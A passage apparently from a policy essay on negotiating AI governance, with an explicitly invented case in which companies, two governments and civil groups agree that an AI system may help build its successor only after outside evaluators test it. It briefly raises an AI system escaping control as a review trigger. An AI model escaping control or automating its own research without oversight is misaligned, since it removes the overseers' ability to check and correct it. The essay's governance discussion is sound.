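5. **New options.** If the authority prefers an option that nobody proposed, the parties get ten days to comment before it decides.

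The first rule prevents a party from sending everything to a friendly government. If there are three options, the authority should also announce how it will compare them, since the order of votes can decide the result. The duty to explain later changes is a lesson from the French climate convention.

The fallback in the third rule will be the hardest to agree on. Campaigners would want AI development to stop until the authority decides, while companies would want to continue to keep their lead. This clause combines lessons from earlier processes but is itself untested. It also cannot force a parliament to answer, so the parties should ask the authority to accept the clause publicly at the start.

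### Illustration: when AI may automate its own research

*This process is invented, and its parties cooperate more than real ones probably would.*

The companies Alder and Birch come from two rival countries, Norland and Sudland. Both governments also take part, along with a group that wants a halt, a union federation and a civil rights organisation. They have to decide when AI may automate its own research, meaning that it designs and runs the experiments that produce its successor without a person approving each one. A judge from Norland and an engineer from Sudland convene the talks under a mandate that allows any answer, including "never".

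In the first two weeks, the parties sign the arbitration clause, and 60 people sort 40 statements online. Several safety researchers at the companies sort them in much the same way as the campaigners for a halt. The conveners invite two of these researchers to join as individuals, in addition to the official delegates.

In weeks 3 and 4, the groups write their visions separately:

| Group | The world it wants in 2040 | When may AI automate its own research? |
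|---|---|---|
| Alder and Birch | AI does most research and has cured many diseases | When a company's own tests show that it can control the system |
| Norland | Norland leads in AI, and its rivals cannot threaten it | When the government grants a licence, or earlier if Sudland starts |
| Sudland | Every country has access to advanced AI | When both governments agree and share the benefits |
| Halt group | People have powerful tools but no superintelligence | Never, unless the public consents |
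| Union federation and civil rights organisation | People keep good jobs and can challenge decisions by AI | When the people affected have a say |

The groups' visions have little in common. In weeks 5 and 6, the groups test them against the five scenarios and build the model with *t* and *g*. None of the groups wants two untested generations of AI to exist, but they hold this position for different reasons, so they have found an incompletely theorized agreement. The companies fear that they could not trace a fault, and each government fears that the other could get a dangerous system unnoticed. The halt group worries about losing control, while the union federation and the civil rights organisation want time to check the effects on workers.

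From week 7 to week 10, a drafter takes a single text through five versions. In a contest over the third, an engineer evades the rule for "successors" by calling a new model an update. The fourth version therefore defines a successor by its test results. The final version says:

- An AI system may help to build its successor only after outside evaluators have finished testing it.
- The evaluators have at most 60 days, and they come from both countries.
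- The company may continue if the system passes and must stop if it fails.

The parties cannot agree on what happens if a test is inconclusive. The companies want to continue for 30 days while a person approves every experiment. The halt group wants them to stop until a test is clear.

In week 11, the conveners ask the parties whether they will support the agreement. Birch will sign with a reservation about its trade secrets. The halt group will also sign, but states that it accepts the text only as a temporary limit and that no test can replace public consent. The civil rights organisation will not sign because the tests do not cover discrimination, but it will not obstruct the agreement.

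Since there is no higher authority, the open question then goes to both governments, which have until week 16 to answer. Under the clause, the companies may continue after an inconclusive test only if both governments allow it. Norland's parliament votes to allow it because a delay would hold back medical research. Sudland's government refuses because it cannot check from abroad whether a person approves each experiment. The stricter answer therefore applies in both countries, and both governments publish their reasons.

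Alder dislikes the result but accepted it in advance because the same rule binds Birch. But if only Alder's tests are inconclusive, it will fall behind and may press Norland to leave. The agreement therefore requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal, during which inspections continue and Sudland can prepare its response.

The parties will review the text after a year. The evaluators can start a review earlier if they can no longer finish a test in 60 days, if a company outside the agreement automates its research, or if a system escapes control. The review can take up to 60 days, and the existing rule applies until the parties agree on a new rule.

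### What can be done in weeks

The invented process takes 16 weeks, which is fast. The biomass dialogue took a year, and its interviews alone ran from August to October. Barnes advises organisers to "go slow to go fast", because people who help shape a process are more likely to support its result. But an AI process that takes two years could finish after the research it was meant to regulate.

Some parts of the process are quick. The contest over self-driving vehicles lasted about two hours, and Midgley can run a backcasting workshop in half a day if he leaves out planning measures. His preparation has taken from a day to 18 months, depending on how long he spent finding out who had a stake and what they disagreed about.

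A rough guide for the AI dispute might look like this:

| Time | What the parties can do | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | State their aims separately, work on a single text, and agree on one temporary measure | A systematic search for missing viewpoints, and time to consult their members |
| Four months | Add an online Q sort, a ready-made set of scenarios, a simple model, a contest and a referral | Long interviews, and much of the chance to build trust |
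| A year or more | Interview people in depth, build a better model and practise decisions with it | Possibly the chance to act before AI automates its own research |

A rushed process is hardest on the smaller groups. A civil rights group may have one person for the talks, who also has other work, and a union delegate may need a members' vote before agreeing to anything. If organisers have only two weeks, they should send documents early, keep them short and pay for extra staff at the smaller groups.

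The first agreement should also be narrow and temporary. Two governments could agree within weeks to notify each other before an AI system begins to build its successor, and keep that rule in place for six months while slower talks continue. They would probably need longer to agree on a permanent test for superintelligence, and rushing the text would leave its hardest terms undefined.
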